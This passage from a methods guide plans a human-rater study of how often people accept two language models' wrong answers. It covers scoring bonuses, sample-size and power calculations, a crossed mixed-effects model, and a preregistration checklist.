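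This is a bigger problem for the confidence ratings than for the verdicts, because the more likely verdict still paid more. But the researchers counted "unsure" as rejection, so pushing unsure raters to choose a side could have increased the number of wrong answers they accepted.

The quadratic bonus also penalizes small misstatements only weakly. With a maximum of $1 per answer, a rater who believes 70% but states 80% loses only a cent on average. Stating 50% guarantees 75 cents, which may appeal to people who dislike risk. Small bonuses on many answers reduce that appeal, and the instructions should state plainly that honest estimates earn the most on average.

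### How many raters

In the invented example, raters accept 50% of A's shared errors and 60% of B's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments needed per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The value 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists.

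Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because a lenient rater is lenient about many answers. If each rater judges m wrong answers and any two of those judgments correlate at ρ, the required number grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 wrong answers per rater and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The team needs 385 × 2.9 ÷ 20, or about 56 raters per model. Testing both models in both versions takes four such groups, or 224 people. This total doesn't cover judgments of errors that only one model made.

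Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that an analysis can make evidence look stronger than it is if it ignores that the same people rate many items. They resampled safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, a simulated comparison of two models gave p = .045 when they tracked each rater across conversations and p = .019 when they didn't.

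### Why more raters can't replace questions

The figure of 56 raters does not account for differences between questions. B's wrong answer may be much more convincing than A's on one question and much less convincing on another. With only a few questions in the benchmark, the average gap depends heavily on which ones the team chose.

Suppose the true gap between the models varies across questions with a standard deviation of τ. With N judgments per model and q questions that both models got wrong, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly:

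variance ≈ (2.9 × 0.49 ÷ N) + (τ² ÷ q)

The 0.49 comes from the sample-size formula (0.25 + 0.24). Adding raters increases N, which shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The table assumes an average gap of 10 points and a τ of 30 points, so about two-thirds of questions have a gap between −20 and +40 points.

| Shared wrong questions | Power with 56 raters per model | Power with unlimited raters | Raters per model for 80% power |
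|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 32% | impossible |
| 50 | 44% | 65% | impossible |
| 100 | 57% | 92% | 190 |
| 200 | 67% | almost 100% | 87 |
| 400 | 73% | almost 100% | 68 |

With fewer than 71 questions, no number of raters would give 80% power. Under these assumptions, a good plan is 200 questions and 87 raters per model, with each rater judging a different random selection of 20 wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets about nine ratings. A pilot study should estimate τ and the correlation within raters, because the values used here for both are guesses.

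Finding 200 shared errors could be the most expensive part. If each model gets 10% of questions wrong and half of those errors are shared, the team needs 4,000 questions with reliable labels.

Existing studies often have too few items. Judd and colleagues cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge. In the study by Palod and colleagues, half of the judgments of wrong answers were about the same two problems, so recruiting more participants would have done little to show whether the results applied to other problems. *AMEL* (2026), a study of AI judges, estimates that 8,387 observations based on 63 items provided only as much information as about 870 independent ones.

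This benchmark needs only an average across questions, so for a fixed number of judgments, it is better to add questions than raters per question. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but several of their measures compare the whole spread of opinions on each item, and estimating that spread takes many ratings.

These formulas are approximations, so the team should check the plan by simulation. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) explains how to create many artificial datasets with the expected effect, analyze each one and count how often the difference is significant. Its rule of thumb of 1,600 observations per condition is for reaction-time experiments and doesn't carry over to accept-or-reject verdicts.

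The models may differ even if the benchmark finds no significant difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that most comparisons based on human preferences need far more judgments than researchers usually collect. The team should therefore report a confidence interval, which shows how large a difference would be consistent with the data.

### Analyzing the verdicts

A mixed-effects model can account for differences between raters and between questions at the same time. For rater i judging a wrong answer to question j:

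log odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁x + uᵢ + vⱼ + wⱼx

Here x is −½ for model A and +½ for model B, so β₁ is the average difference between the models in log odds. The other terms are:

- uᵢ: how lenient the rater is
- vⱼ: how readily raters accept wrong answers to this question from either model
- wⱼ: how far the gap between the models on this question differs from the average gap

The terms u, v and w are random effects, which means the analysis treats the raters and questions as samples from larger groups and estimates how much they vary. They are crossed because each rater judges many questions and each question has many raters. In the statistical software R, with the lme4 package, the model is:

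`glmer(accept ~ x + (1 | rater) + (1 + x | question), family = binomial)`

Leaving out wⱼ would mean assuming that the gap between the models is the same on every question, which usually makes the result look more certain than it is. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows how the choice of random effects can change which claims about a ranking the data support. If each rater judged both models, the analysis would also need a term for how the gap varies between raters.

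Log odds are hard to interpret, so the team should convert the results into an average acceptance rate for each model. To estimate sensitivity as well, it can include the right answers in the analysis and use z in place of log odds. If right answers are coded +½ and wrong ones −½, the coefficient for correctness is d′. To compare original and rewritten answers, the team needs a term for the version and another for how the version changes the gap between the models. Detecting a 10-point change in that gap takes about twice as many judgments per group as detecting a 10-point gap.

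Results from testing only two models apply to those two and not to language models in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against generalizing beyond the tested models when there are fewer than five.

### What to preregister and report

A preregistration is a public, dated plan that researchers file before analyzing the data. Jones and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments and published the data and analysis code. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on measuring whether legal text keeps its meaning, includes a completed form that gives the number of evaluators, their expertise, whether they were paid and whether the researchers already knew them. The form also gives the study's power, which was only 0.33.

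| Part of the benchmark | Preregister | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Source, selection rule, sampling from each group | Number in each group, pretest accuracy, weights |
| Labels | Who sets them, rule for disputed answers | Agreement between experts, number of disputed answers |
| Versions | Common length and format, rules for checking claims | Both sets of results, failed rewrites, changes the checkers missed |
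| Raters | Recruitment, time limit, search rule, what they know about the error rate | Exclusions by group, time taken, outside sources used |
| Payment | Exact formula and instructions | Average bonus, spread of stated probabilities |
| Sample size | Smallest gap of interest, assumed correlation and τ | Raters, questions, judgments, estimated correlation and τ |
| Analysis | Main comparison, full statistical model, cutoff for acceptance | Hit and false acceptance rates with confidence intervals, d′, c, anonymous raw ratings |
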